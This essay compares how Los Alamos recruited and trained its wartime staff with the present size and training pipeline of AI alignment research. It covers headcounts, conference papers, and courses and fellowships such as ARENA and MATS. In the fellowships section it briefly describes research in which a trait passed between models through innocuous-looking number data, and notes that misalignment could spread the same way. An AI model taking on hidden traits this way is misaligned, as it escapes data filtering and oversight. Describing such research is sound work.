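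Serber summarised what the 1942 conference had established and what physicists had learned since, and explained which quantities still needed measuring. The staff and visiting consultants then planned a research program to fill the gaps, in a series of conferences in the second half of the month. Later arrivals had to read the notes from his lectures, known as *The Los Alamos Primer*. When David Hawkins wrote the wartime volume of the official history in 1946, he thought the lectures still gave an adequate account of the basic nuclear physics.

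The laboratory taught its staff essential material after they arrived, but it relied on their earlier training to do so in only five lectures. Serber could move that quickly because his listeners already understood neutrons, cross sections and quantum mechanics, and many had learned from the same review articles. A chemist or engineer without that background could have followed the general idea but probably couldn't have used it in a calculation.

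Training continued less formally in a weekly colloquium, open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent experience. Groves considered it a security hazard. Oppenheimer defended it, arguing that people who understood the whole project would better understand the need for secrecy. Hawkins and colleagues say its main purpose was to maintain a sense of common effort, and that passing on information was less important.

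### How many people came

Oppenheimer, Manley and McMillan planned the laboratory for about 100 scientists. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the first building contracts included temporary housing for about 300 people. The laboratory had no military staff in its first five months, so all 250 staff in July 1943 were civilians. In May 1945 it had 2,231 staff, of whom 1,109 were civilians and nearly all the rest were soldiers.

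Hawkins and colleagues say that the workforce doubled about every nine months. The head counts for July 1943 and July 1945 imply that it doubled slightly faster, about every seven months. Housing did not keep up, so recruits spent the summer of 1943 in a lodge 14 miles away. The shortage made it harder to attract and keep staff throughout the war.

Nobody seems to have published the number of physicists or people with doctorates at Los Alamos. The official history divides the civilians of May 1945 into five occupational groups, of which scientists and senior administrators were the largest. The earlier estimate of the refugees' share assumed 400 to 600 civilian scientists, which would be 36 to 54 per cent of the civilians and is consistent with that ranking.

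The scientists at Los Alamos were young, with an average age of 29.4 in mid-1945 and a most common age of 27. Only one was over 58. If prewar students took as long to earn a doctorate as students did in 1958, they finished at 29 or 30, and roughly half the scientists were too young to have one. Many students probably finished faster before the war, so the share with doctorates was perhaps somewhat higher than this estimate implies. But the laboratory clearly hired people like Diven, who were partway through their training. A small group of highly trained staff were under 22.

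### How many years of doctorates this represents

American universities awarded about 155 physics doctorates a year in the late 1930s, and dividing this workforce by that number gives one measure of its size.

| Group at Los Alamos | People | Years of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the original plan | About 100 | 0.6 |
| Entire staff, July 1943 | 250 | 1.6 |
| Civilian physicists, 1945 (assumed) | 200 to 400 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
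| All civilian scientists, 1945 (high estimate) | 600 | 3.9 |

The second and fourth rows are deliberately too high, because they count secretaries, machinists, chemists and metallurgists as physicists. The third relies on a guess that between half and two thirds of the civilian scientists were physicists. All four rows treat everyone as having a doctorate. Los Alamos probably used less than one year's output of physicists in its first summer and between one and two and a half years' output by the end of the war.

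The original staff of 100 scientists was smaller than the laboratory's reputation might suggest, but the government could have trained that many from scratch in a year or two only if every new physicist in the country had gone to Los Alamos. The 100 were equivalent to about 4 per cent of the roughly 2,300 American physicists with doctorates. If the laboratory had hired only new graduates and recruited the same 4 per cent of them, it would have gained six or seven a year and needed 15 years to reach 100. With top priority it might have recruited a quarter of each year's graduates, but reaching 100 would still have taken two and a half years, slightly longer than the laboratory took to build the bomb.

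New graduates would also have been poor substitutes for the people Oppenheimer wanted to recruit first. Bethe, Bacher and Segrè had each done research for a decade or more. The sum counts each of them as one doctorate, the same as a new graduate, so it understates how much the laboratory drew from the existing stock of physicists.

Los Alamos also recruited many young people without doctorates. If half-trained students could do useful work under experienced leaders, the workforce available in 1943 was larger than the 2,300 people with doctorates. The laboratory could absorb these students because it had enough senior people to direct them, and the students had at least studied physics for several years.

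### What was gained and lost by recruiting acquaintances

Oppenheimer preferred people he knew partly for convenience, but he also told Conant that a small, isolated group needed warmth and trust, which he could be sure of only with "men whom we have known in the past". Some evidence supports his view. Very few of the people who had left the laboratory by June 1945 were scientists, while skilled workers such as machinists left in much larger numbers. But scientists may have stayed mainly because they found the work more interesting.

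Acquaintance also sped up security checks. Formal clearance was slow, particularly in the first months, so in September 1943 the authorities approved a system in which members of the laboratory vouched for one another's loyalty. However, people who knew a colleague's physics well might know very little about their politics.

Oppenheimer filled some administrative posts in the same way. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* describes how he telephoned David Hawkins, a philosopher and friend from Berkeley, in May 1943. Hawkins became the laboratory's link with the Army post and later took charge of draft deferments. The head of personnel was a physicist who had chaired a university department. Few people had experience administering large research laboratories, and Hawkins conceded that relying on scientists had made the laboratory somewhat less efficient.

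Recruiting through personal networks worked much less well for junior staff. Someone at Los Alamos usually knew the senior scientists the laboratory wanted, and many were eager to come. But the laboratory needed far more junior scientists, whom nobody there had met, and security rules prevented its members from touring universities to find them. In November 1943, after about eight months of relying on personal networks, it turned to Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, who worked from Washington to help with recruiting. Merriam Trytten of the National Roster of Scientific and Technical Personnel, a government register, also spent several months visiting universities and hiring for the laboratory.

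Nobody can say how many good candidates Oppenheimer missed, because no record exists of people he never considered. A physicist at a small college who knew nobody at Berkeley, Cornell or MIT had little chance of an early invitation. All 29 people named among the initial scientific staff were men. Women had earned about 4 per cent of physics doctorates in the 1930s, so one would expect about one woman in a group that size. One can't tell from the list alone whether Oppenheimer's network was narrower than the profession.

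The laboratory's rapid recruiting also left some university departments with fewer physicists. Princeton lost Wilson's team and Richard Feynman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Princeton, NJ* claims that more than two dozen Princeton faculty went to Los Alamos, but it gives no list, and the figure may include graduate students and research staff. Many of the other recruits were already on leave from their universities to work on radar or at the Met Lab, so Oppenheimer's recruiting did not further reduce the number of physicists those departments had left to teach.

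The greater harm was to the next generation of physicists. Annual physics doctorates dropped to a wartime low of 43, less than a third of the late-1930s level. Los Alamos was only one of the causes, as radar, other war research and the draft also took teachers and students. After Japan surrendered, the staff organised lecture courses, which they called "Los Alamos University", so that younger members could make up some of the studies they had missed.

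## What the physics community could not supply

The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate how a bomb should behave and measure the quantities they needed, but few could machine a large metal hemisphere, cast explosive to an exact shape or organise production. The laboratory needed more of these skills as it moved from research to building weapons, and it had to look for them mostly outside university physics departments.

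### The machine shops

The 1943 plans included two main machine shops. V Shop, which made laboratory instruments, had room for 30 machinists and toolmakers, and C Shop, which made weapon parts, had room for about 40. Hawkins and colleagues report that the two shops employed 446 men by the end of June 1945, more than six times as many as planned.

V Shop gave little trouble because it resembled a university workshop, and its foreman, Gus Schultz, had come from one at Wisconsin. In such a shop, a machinist works from a scientist's rough sketch and asks about anything unclear. C Shop was too large for this, and few of its machinists had the training. Draughtsmen therefore had to draw every item in detail, even though the shop made most items singly or in small lots. Scientists complained constantly about the delays.

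Some of the work was also new to the people in charge. The laboratory bought a 60-inch lathe to make large hemispheres for implosion experiments, but it proved useless for them. Rex Peters, the C Shop foreman, whose immediate superiors had not known how to do the job, eventually adapted a boring machine instead.

Machinists were harder to recruit and keep than physicists. In November 1944, after a gentler recruiting effort had failed, six teams of Army and shop representatives went out to hire them. The laboratory had no houses for their families, so it paid them an extra $100 a month to come alone and live in dormitories. A third of the 219 men recruited in November and December had left by January, and well over half of them blamed the living conditions. Hawkins and colleagues remark that these men saw Los Alamos as one war job among many and had little reason to see it differently.

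By 1945 the shortage of toolmaking skill was delaying the bomb. Implosion depended on explosive lenses, blocks of explosive shaped to focus a detonation wave much as a glass lens focuses light. The laboratory needed full-size moulds for casting the lenses by 2 April but did not get them until May. The outside firms that first took on the work could not do it, so the laboratory's machinists developed a method and sent people to teach it to manufacturers. Hawkins and colleagues blame the moulds for most of the delays that spring.

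Physicists also brought habits that suited a peacetime university. They would design apparatus, start building it and then order the missing parts. One group did this with a special camera for the Trinity test and found that nobody stocked the lenses or still made the plate backs. The laboratory had to obtain a government order that made the former manufacturer interrupt its other work. The laboratory's purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago employed about 300 people at their peak, more than the whole laboratory had in July 1943.

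### Chemists, metallurgists and explosives workers

Chemists and metallurgists had to purify plutonium, turn it into metal and shape it, although nobody had seen more than tiny amounts of it before 1944. By July 1945 nearly 400 people worked in the Chemistry and Metallurgy Division. They had useful general training but had to learn plutonium's hazards on the job. When the laboratory was expecting its first sizeable quantities of plutonium, its chief doctor, Louis Hempelmann, visited a luminous-paint company in Boston to see how its staff handled radium, which is dangerous in a similar way.

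Casting explosives was an established industrial trade, so the laboratory could hire people who already knew it. All the supervisors at its casting plant had done such work, which made it easier to teach the others how to avoid poisoning. This is probably the best example of a shortage the laboratory could solve simply by finding the right people. C Shop could not hire people with experience making its hemispheres, because nobody had made them before.

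### The Special Engineer Detachment

The laboratory found junior scientists and skilled technicians hardest to hire, partly because the Army was drafting them. The Army had created the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) for such men on 22 May 1943. *Special Engineer Detachment*, a history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, gives its original strength as 334, while Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* gives an initial allotment of 675. Hawkins and colleagues give "about 300", which is closer to the smaller number.

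The detachment let the laboratory keep employees after the Army drafted them, and supplied technical staff for posts that no civilian could fill, according to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). Edith Truslow, who had served at Los Alamos as an Army lieutenant, wrote this account of the project's non-scientific side. In February 1944, for instance, the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors. The laboratory had a small but essential group of that age, and could keep them only by having the Army assign them back to it as soldiers.

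Most of the men came straight from the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent soldiers to universities for technical courses. They were mainly mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers. Many worked directly with scientists, and others became mechanics, machinists or electronics technicians (Spivey, 2025, *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*). Nearly 475 had arrived by the end of 1943.

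Seidel gives 1,823 men for the SED in 1945, and Truslow dates that figure to October, two months after the war ended. The laboratory had only about 1,250 military staff in July. Perhaps the detachment grew after Japan's surrender, or perhaps some of its men worked at the site but not on the laboratory's own staff. A laboratory count in May 1945 found that 29 per cent of the men had degrees, including several with doctorates. The staff then included roughly 1,000 to 1,100 SED men, so about 300 were graduates.

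Accounts also disagree about the soldiers' share of the workforce. Seidel and Y-12 both give 42 per cent for everyone in uniform, not just the SED. The official head count for May 1945 gives half. The SED alone made up slightly less than half of the staff, because the count of those in uniform also included officers and members of the Women's Army Corps. Half is the better figure for the last months of the war, and the lower figure may describe an earlier month, when the detachment was smaller.

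Soldiers did the same work as civilians under worse conditions. They could not bring their wives to Los Alamos, and at first they had to get up for drill at dawn after working late into the night. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who led the explosives work, threatened to resign over their treatment. Conditions improved after the detachment got a new commander in August 1944. In the machine shops, soldiers worked 54 hours a week beside civilians who earned much more, and Hawkins and colleagues thought the soldiers were perhaps slightly better at the job. Conscription therefore supplied the laboratory with workers who couldn't resign if they disliked the dormitories, which recruiting could not do.

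### What the soldiers learned

Benjamin Bederson, a soldier in the detachment who later became a physicist at New York University, thought the detachment had produced many scientists by accident. In *SED Alumni*, he describes most of the men's scientific credentials as "quite minimal", but they worked beside senior scientists, attended their lectures and often took on real responsibility. He names ten who went on to distinguished careers, including the mathematician Peter Lax and the physicist Val Fitch.

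A list of successes cannot show how much the average soldier learned, and some people on it arrived well trained, such as Heinz Barschall, who had earned a physics doctorate at Princeton in 1940. Bederson also remembers "never more than a few hundred" soldiers, far below the official count, so he may have been thinking only of those who did research.

Richard Feynman's computing group gives a better idea of how quickly people could learn. Soldiers in the group ran IBM machines that did arithmetic with numbers punched on cards, and nobody told them what the numbers meant until Feynman got permission to explain. He recalled that they then worked through the night, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. Feynman liked a good story and may have exaggerated the change. But the first SED men reached Los Alamos in October 1943, 21 months before the Trinity test,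 so they had at most that long to learn the work they did for it.

That is evidence against the strictest version of the claim that a crash program cannot train people. Someone with part of an engineering degree could become useful within months if an expert had already divided up the problem. Becoming an expert took much longer. Fitch learned to be a good assistant during the war. He returned to Los Alamos for the summer of 1948, finished his doctorate at Columbia in 1954, nine years after the war ended, and won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

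### The women who did the calculations

Before the punched-card machines arrived in 1944, people did the laboratory's arithmetic on desk calculators. These were so scarce at the start that the minutes of a March 1943 meeting recorded, "with some triumph", the loan of one from Berkeley. Many of the operators were women, including several scientists' wives. Mary Frankel, who was married to the theorist Stanley Frankel, helped break the physicists' equations into simple steps that the operators could carry out.

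Feynman used the same method to test the punched-card procedure before the machines came. He gave each woman one operation, such as cubing a number, and had her pass the card to the next. He recalled that the women worked as fast as he expected the machines to, and that the machines' only advantage was that they did not get tired. Dividing the work this way let people who knew little physics do calculations that would otherwise have occupied trained theorists.

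The laboratory also made poor use of some women's training at first. The Women's Army Corps had about 260 members at Los Alamos by August 1945. Truslow writes that many had technical qualifications but that the Army started all of them in basic jobs. Several later did scientific research, while others worked as librarians, telephone operators, drivers and hospital technicians. A nursery school allowed some mothers of young children to work part-time.

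### The reorganisation of August 1944

The laboratory had organised itself around building gun-type bombs. When measurements in the summer of 1944 ruled out a plutonium gun, Oppenheimer had to move much of the staff to implosion, which few of them had worked on. He created two divisions. Robert Bacher's Weapon Physics Division studied implosions experimentally, and Kistiakowsky's Explosives Division developed the lenses and detonators. Both took over groups from the old physics and ordnance divisions. Robert Wilson kept most of the remaining experimental physicists, and a single team continued work on the uranium gun, which had turned out to be fairly simple.

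The theorists stayed in one division, but each theoretical group became responsible for advising particular experimental groups and attended their meetings. Abandoning the plutonium gun freed some chemists and physicists, and the implosion program absorbed them easily.

Many skills carried over because physicists could answer new questions about implosion with familiar techniques. In one experiment, a team put highly radioactive lanthanum at the centre of a metal sphere, surrounded the sphere with explosive and detonated it. As the metal became denser, it blocked more of the radiation, and detectors recorded the change. Anyone who had built radiation counters before the war understood how to make that measurement. Handling the lanthanum was less familiar. Accidents and equipment failures overexposed the chemists for about six months, until they had a reliable remote-control system.

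Transfers alone did not provide enough people, so Bacher and two administrators looked for staff at the project's other sites. They brought back a considerable group of civilian scientists from the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, as well as more soldiers. Hawkins and colleagues write that several senior people also joined the work.

| Who | Previous work | When | Work for Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi | Met Lab | September 1944 | Led a new division and oversaw research and theory |
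| Samuel Allison | Director of the Met Lab | November 1944 | Scheduled the implosion program |
| Hartley Rowe | Chief engineer of the United Fruit Company | November 1944 | Took designs from test models to production |
| Charles Lauritsen's group | Caltech rocket project | From November 1944 | Worked on detonators, fuses and lens moulds, mostly in California |

Fermi and Allison belonged to the nuclear physics community, but Rowe did not. He had been a technical adviser to General Eisenhower and knew how to get things manufactured, and he helped the laboratory find machinists. Lauritsen's group combined the two backgrounds. Lauritsen had been a nuclear physicist before the war, and his group had nearly finished developing rockets when Oppenheimer approached him. A nuclear physicist could evidently learn weapons engineering, but Lauritsen had learned it on another project before Los Alamos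 needed him.

Eleven months passed between the reorganisation and the Trinity test. The Explosives Division fired its first lens test in November 1944, and by the end of February the laboratory had settled on the design it would use. Moving trained people to a new problem therefore took less time than a doctorate. It also required expanding several groups to many times their original size, and the laboratory still had to drop alternative designs to meet its deadline.

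### The lost doctorates

The military projects that employed physicists also cut the number of new physicists universities trained. Kaiser notes that dozens of projects besides radar and the bomb drew students away. Annual physics doctorates fell from 186 in 1941 to a wartime low of 43, a drop larger than the 100 scientists in Oppenheimer's original plan for the laboratory. If output averaged half the 1941 level for four years, the country produced about 370 fewer physics doctorates than it would have at the 1941 rate.

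Much of this disruption was only a delay, since students came back after the war. The government had in effect met its wartime needs by reducing its future supply of physicists, but the war ended before the shortage could do much harm to weapons research. The shortage would have done more harm if building the bomb had taken ten years.

### Why the bomb looked like physicists' work

In August 1945 the government published an official account of the project, known as the Smyth Report after its author, Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor who had complained when Oppenheimer took his team. *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War* (Kaiser, 2007) summarises the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz's argument that secrecy rules gave the public a misleading picture of who had built the bomb. Smyth could include only information that had "no bearing on the production of atomic bombs". This excluded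 most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering but allowed theoretical physics, much of which scientists had published before the war. Readers could easily conclude that theorists had done most of the work.

Schwartz's argument explains why a physicist's account of the project contained so little about the people who made the materials and parts. Kaiser adds that the theorists at Los Alamos could not work out the design from first principles. They needed measurements and test explosions, and depended on ballistics, metallurgy and electrical engineering as much as on nuclear theory.

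The Smyth Report cannot fully explain the theorists' reputation, because many people rejected that picture at the time. According to Kaiser, journalists and politicians between 1945 and 1948 usually located the "secret" of the bomb in raw materials, factories and practical know-how. One congressman credited "the trained fingers of the technician", and Smyth himself denied in *Life* that the secret was a formula someone could write on a slip of paper. Formulas and theorists became the usual answer only after September 1948, when the House Un-American Activities Committee claimed that a scientist had given a formula to a communist agent. The Smyth Report probably made theorists prominent, and the spy scares then made them seem more important than everyone else.

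The size of the workforce supports Schwartz. Kaiser counts more than 125,000 people at over 30 sites. The estimated 200 to 400 civilian physicists at Los Alamos in 1945 made up 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of that total. Other physicists worked elsewhere in the project, but even a few thousand would have been far fewer than the people who built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

But head counts are a poor guide to how hard people were to replace. A construction company could replace a carpenter in a week, while the government had no second Bethe to hire. Machinists fell in between. They were scarce enough to delay the bomb, but two recruiting drives and the draft brought in several hundred within about a year.

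### Germany had physicists and no bomb

Germany is a partial test of how much trained physicists could achieve without the rest. Most of its physicists kept their posts despite the dismissals, including Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, and Walther Bothe, an expert on nuclear measurement. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, also stayed. The German Army began organising uranium research in September 1939, when the American effort was barely under way.

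The usual estimate is that about 70 scientists worked on German uranium research at its height, many of them part-time and scattered among rival institutes. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, and Germany built no full-scale plant to separate uranium-235.

Historians and participants have offered three main explanations. Samuel Goudsmit, a Michigan physicist, led the scientific side of the Allied mission that investigated German research. He argued in *Alsos* (1947) that Heisenberg's group had not understood how a bomb would work and that Nazi rule had made German science complacent and badly organised. Goudsmit knew the physics and many of the people, but he wasn't a detached judge, since the Nazis had murdered his parents.

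Thomas Powers argued nearly the opposite in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). He thought Heisenberg knew enough to build a bomb and deliberately discouraged his government from trying. The best evidence against this comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists. On the evening they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave his colleagues an estimate of the critical mass that was far too high. About a week later he gave them a roughly correct one. This suggests he had never done the calculation carefully, though it also shows how fast a good theorist could correct the mistake once he had a reason to.

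Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), puts more weight on a decision made early in 1942. German army officials expected the war to end before anyone could build a nuclear weapon, so they passed most of the research to civilian bodies. Roosevelt approved building a bomb that same winter. The two governments had broadly similar scientific evidence but very different expectations of how long the war would last, and the United States could spare far more labour and materials.

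Walker's explanation seems the strongest, because it accounts for the missing factories as well as the missing calculation. Heisenberg's error would matter less if nobody was going to produce the uranium-235 anyway. But the explanations overlap. If a physicist in Germany had calculated the right critical mass, as Frisch and Peierls did, officials might have been persuaded that a bomb could come in time, and Frisch and Peierls had both left because of the Nazis.

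On any of these explanations, having able nuclear physicists was not enough for Germany to build a bomb. Testing whether they were necessary would require a government that committed the money and factories but lacked the physicists, and the 1940s offer no clean example. The Soviet Union came closest to testing whether written information could replace experience. Its spies supplied documents from Los Alamos, and its physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. They still had to build the plants and learn to handle plutonium themselves, and their first test came four years after Trinity. Kaiser observes that every later nuclear power also took longer than the United States. He thinks this is because countries cannot get industrial capacity from documents, or tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it.

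## How many people do technical alignment research, and how they are trained

Stephen McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, roughly a quarter of the number of American physicists with doctorates in 1941. Technical AI safety is usually a somewhat wider category than technical alignment research. He gives the figure in a comment on the online forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, along with a full-time equivalent of 500 for non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he estimated 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

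### How McAleese counted

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical organisations. For each one, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then guessed how many people worked full-time on safety. Excluding organisations that had closed, the total was 604 or 620 people, depending on the version of the list.

The largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. The AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 40, 30 and 15, together only about one in seven of the people counted. That is surprisingly few, since OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees by then, and one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese looked for teams that worked full-time on safety research, and he accepted that he could have missed many company staff who do such work only some of the time.

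McAleese probably also missed many academics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while his list had 10. The researcher also knew of academics who work on safety but don't belong to any organisation that uses the word, and noticed that several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had really counted the staff of AI safety organisations. Some of those organisations mainly train or house other people, so not all of the 600 are researchers.

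The non-technical count is even less reliable. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them dealt with risks from advanced AI. Some of the apparent fivefold growth since 2022 may come from a looser definition.

The two technical estimates imply growth of 26 per cent a year. McAleese's fitted curve gives 21 per cent, partly because it overstates the early numbers, which makes later growth look slower than it was. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since it began, but in 2025 he simplified this and gave each one its present size in every year of its existence. DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010, and the total for 2016 is above 100, where the earlier version had fewer than 50. Someone who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people,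 compared with about 50 on the new curve, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

The 2025 list also includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese hadn't found then. One commenter reasoned that the new list probably misses organisations too, and that the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or between 900 and 1,200.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21 to 26 per cent would give about 750 FTEs, and the largest correction for uncounted people would double that. A range of 750 to 1,500 seems reasonable, although both ends depend on one person's list.

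### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Counting papers does not require knowing which organisations to look for. In 2026 a small project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine learning conferences, into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety, which covered work on frontier systems and misalignment; truthfulness and reliability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class.

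| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and nobody thinks the number of safety researchers did. Much of the increase must have come from people who were already doing machine learning research and wrote a paper on a safety topic. The project's check of affiliations and acknowledgements supports this. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 (about 16 per cent) of the 954 papers from 2026 that the project could retrieve. The check probably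 misses about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change the result.

The definition is broad enough that it can include papers written without any interest in alignment. The largest topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and another 298 papers are about adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. The definition is narrower elsewhere, and the count includes only nine papers on AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned. The count also misses much safety research that appears as reports and blog posts, which the conferences don't publish.

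If each of the 999 papers in 2026 had three authors who appeared on no other paper, there would be about 3,000 authors, many of whom would have spent only a few months on the subject. So besides the 750 to 1,500 dedicated staff, there may be a few thousand people with some experience, almost all of whom are missed by a count of organisations.

### Courses

People usually enter the field through an introductory course, often a part-time one from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact. Some then take a technical course, such as the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, described in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. It takes 14 weeks part-time and is meant for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for months.

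ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course in London. It lasts five weeks, but people who already know the basics of neural networks can skip the first. Participants work in pairs on programming exercises. They build a small language model from scratch, learn methods for examining its internals, train systems by reinforcement learning and design tests of what a model can do. They spend the last week on a project of their own.

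ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. It made either 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures), an acceptance rate of 5 or 6 per cent. Twenty-six people finished the course. Another 27 took part in the autumn 2025 course and 29 in the one that winter, for a total of 82 people in ten months.

Participants in the 2026 summer course rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 6.4 afterwards, and their skill in testing language models at 3.7 and 7.3. They guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. These are self-assessments made at the end of a course they had enjoyed. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

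Few of the 26 ARENA participants were beginners. Twelve held or were working towards doctorates, in subjects including neuroscience and particle physics, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Their experience made it possible to teach them in five weeks, much as the physicists' experience meant that Serber needed only five lectures at Los Alamos.

### Fellowships

The next step is usually a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises the newcomer's project. The best known is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS says it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. Its summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks, and its first autumn program lasts ten. The autumn program raises the number of cohorts from two a year to three. In a job advertisement, *Program Talent Manager*, MATS promises at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each cohort.

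MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for the summer 2026 selection. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. It could perhaps have grown by half by taking those 63 as well, though mentors may have ranked some of them only as reserves.

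A member of MATS's staff writes in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that the acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on one fellowship application, including a coding test and a trial task, and not getting an offer.

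There is reason to doubt how well this process picks future researchers. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts, a standard coding test helped to predict who got in but had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. The whole application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. (MATS summarises this as "at most" about 25 per cent, but that is closer to the average.) Mentors rated only fellows, who had all done well in selection, so the same information might still separate strong applicants from weak ones in the whole pool. Even so, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

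MATS is expensive for a short program. It offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, housing, food, and $24,000 worth of computing. For a cohort of 120, the stipends and computing alone would cost about $5.2 million.

Anthropic runs a longer fellowship. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists four months of full-time research, $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 a person in total. Fellows mostly use models and computers from outside the company and aim to produce a paper. In one project that Anthropic describes, researchers had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, provided both had started from the same base model. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data. People still in training can evidently produce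 original results if someone experienced helps them choose the question.

The Astra Fellowship, run by the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts about six months, according to vivekstills's *Programs Directory*. SPAR is part-time and remote, so participants can keep a job or a university place while they work on a mentor's project. Neither vivekstills nor yeedrag, who applied to SPAR, says how many people these programs take.

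### Doctorates

A doctorate is the slowest route into alignment research and the one most like a prewar physicist's training. Nobody seems to have counted doctorates on alignment, partly because universities award them in computer science or another established subject.

McAleese lists 14 active university groups with about 125 FTEs between them. If these were all doctoral students who took five years to finish, the groups would produce about 25 doctorates a year. The actual number is lower because some of the 125 are professors and postdoctoral researchers, but departments that McAleese left out also train people who work on safety.

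Many people do a fellowship as well as a doctorate. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts. The reported share for the next cohort is only 8 per cent, but that cohort's percentages add up to 75, so MATS probably lacks data for a quarter of the applicants.

### From a first course to a research post

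The dates of the 2026 programs show how long the route can take. A software engineer who finished an introductory course at the end of 2025 could have applied to ARENA by 8 March, taken its coding test and interview, and learned on 15 April that she had a place. ARENA ran from 25 May to 26 June.

She could have applied to the winter MATS program by 6 September. If she passed the general application, she would take one or two standard assessments, then apply to individual mentors, who hold interviews and set trial tasks in October. MATS sends offers in November, and the program starts on 19 January 2027. If it lasts 12 weeks, as the summer one did, she would finish in mid-April, 13 months after applying to ARENA. She would have spent 17 weeks in training and most of the rest applying and waiting.

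After that she might do another fellowship or get a job at an organisation such as Apollo Research or METR, which both test AI models and have hired ARENA alumni. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Jazon Szabo, who already had a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships, MATS and LASR.

A government in a hurry could shorten this. The programs hold application rounds because they have far more applicants than places and run on fixed dates, so adding places would remove some of the waiting. The 17 weeks of training would be harder to shorten. Training is this short only because the engineer could already program and had probably spent years learning to do it well.

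### What graduates go on to do

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". An earlier announcement gave about 80 per cent. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found a similar proportion for several fellowships, using the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni. He treats his results as a rough guide, because he had to decide himself who counted as working in AI safety and could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to mention it.

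MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, though it warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Some of the results are hard to believe as reported. Among 18 respondents from one recent cohort, 94 per cent worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or someone coded the answers wrongly.

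When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. These answers suggest that a good part of a fellowship's value comes from helping employers recognise people who could already do the work. An emergency program that hired people directly would need that help less.

Anthropic says that over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. Since the company chose the fellows and supervised them for four months, this figure partly measures how well the fellowship works as a hiring process.

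Some MATS alumni do work other than AI safety. In an earlier MATS survey, one had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds new models, and another split their time at Anthropic between pretraining and alignment.

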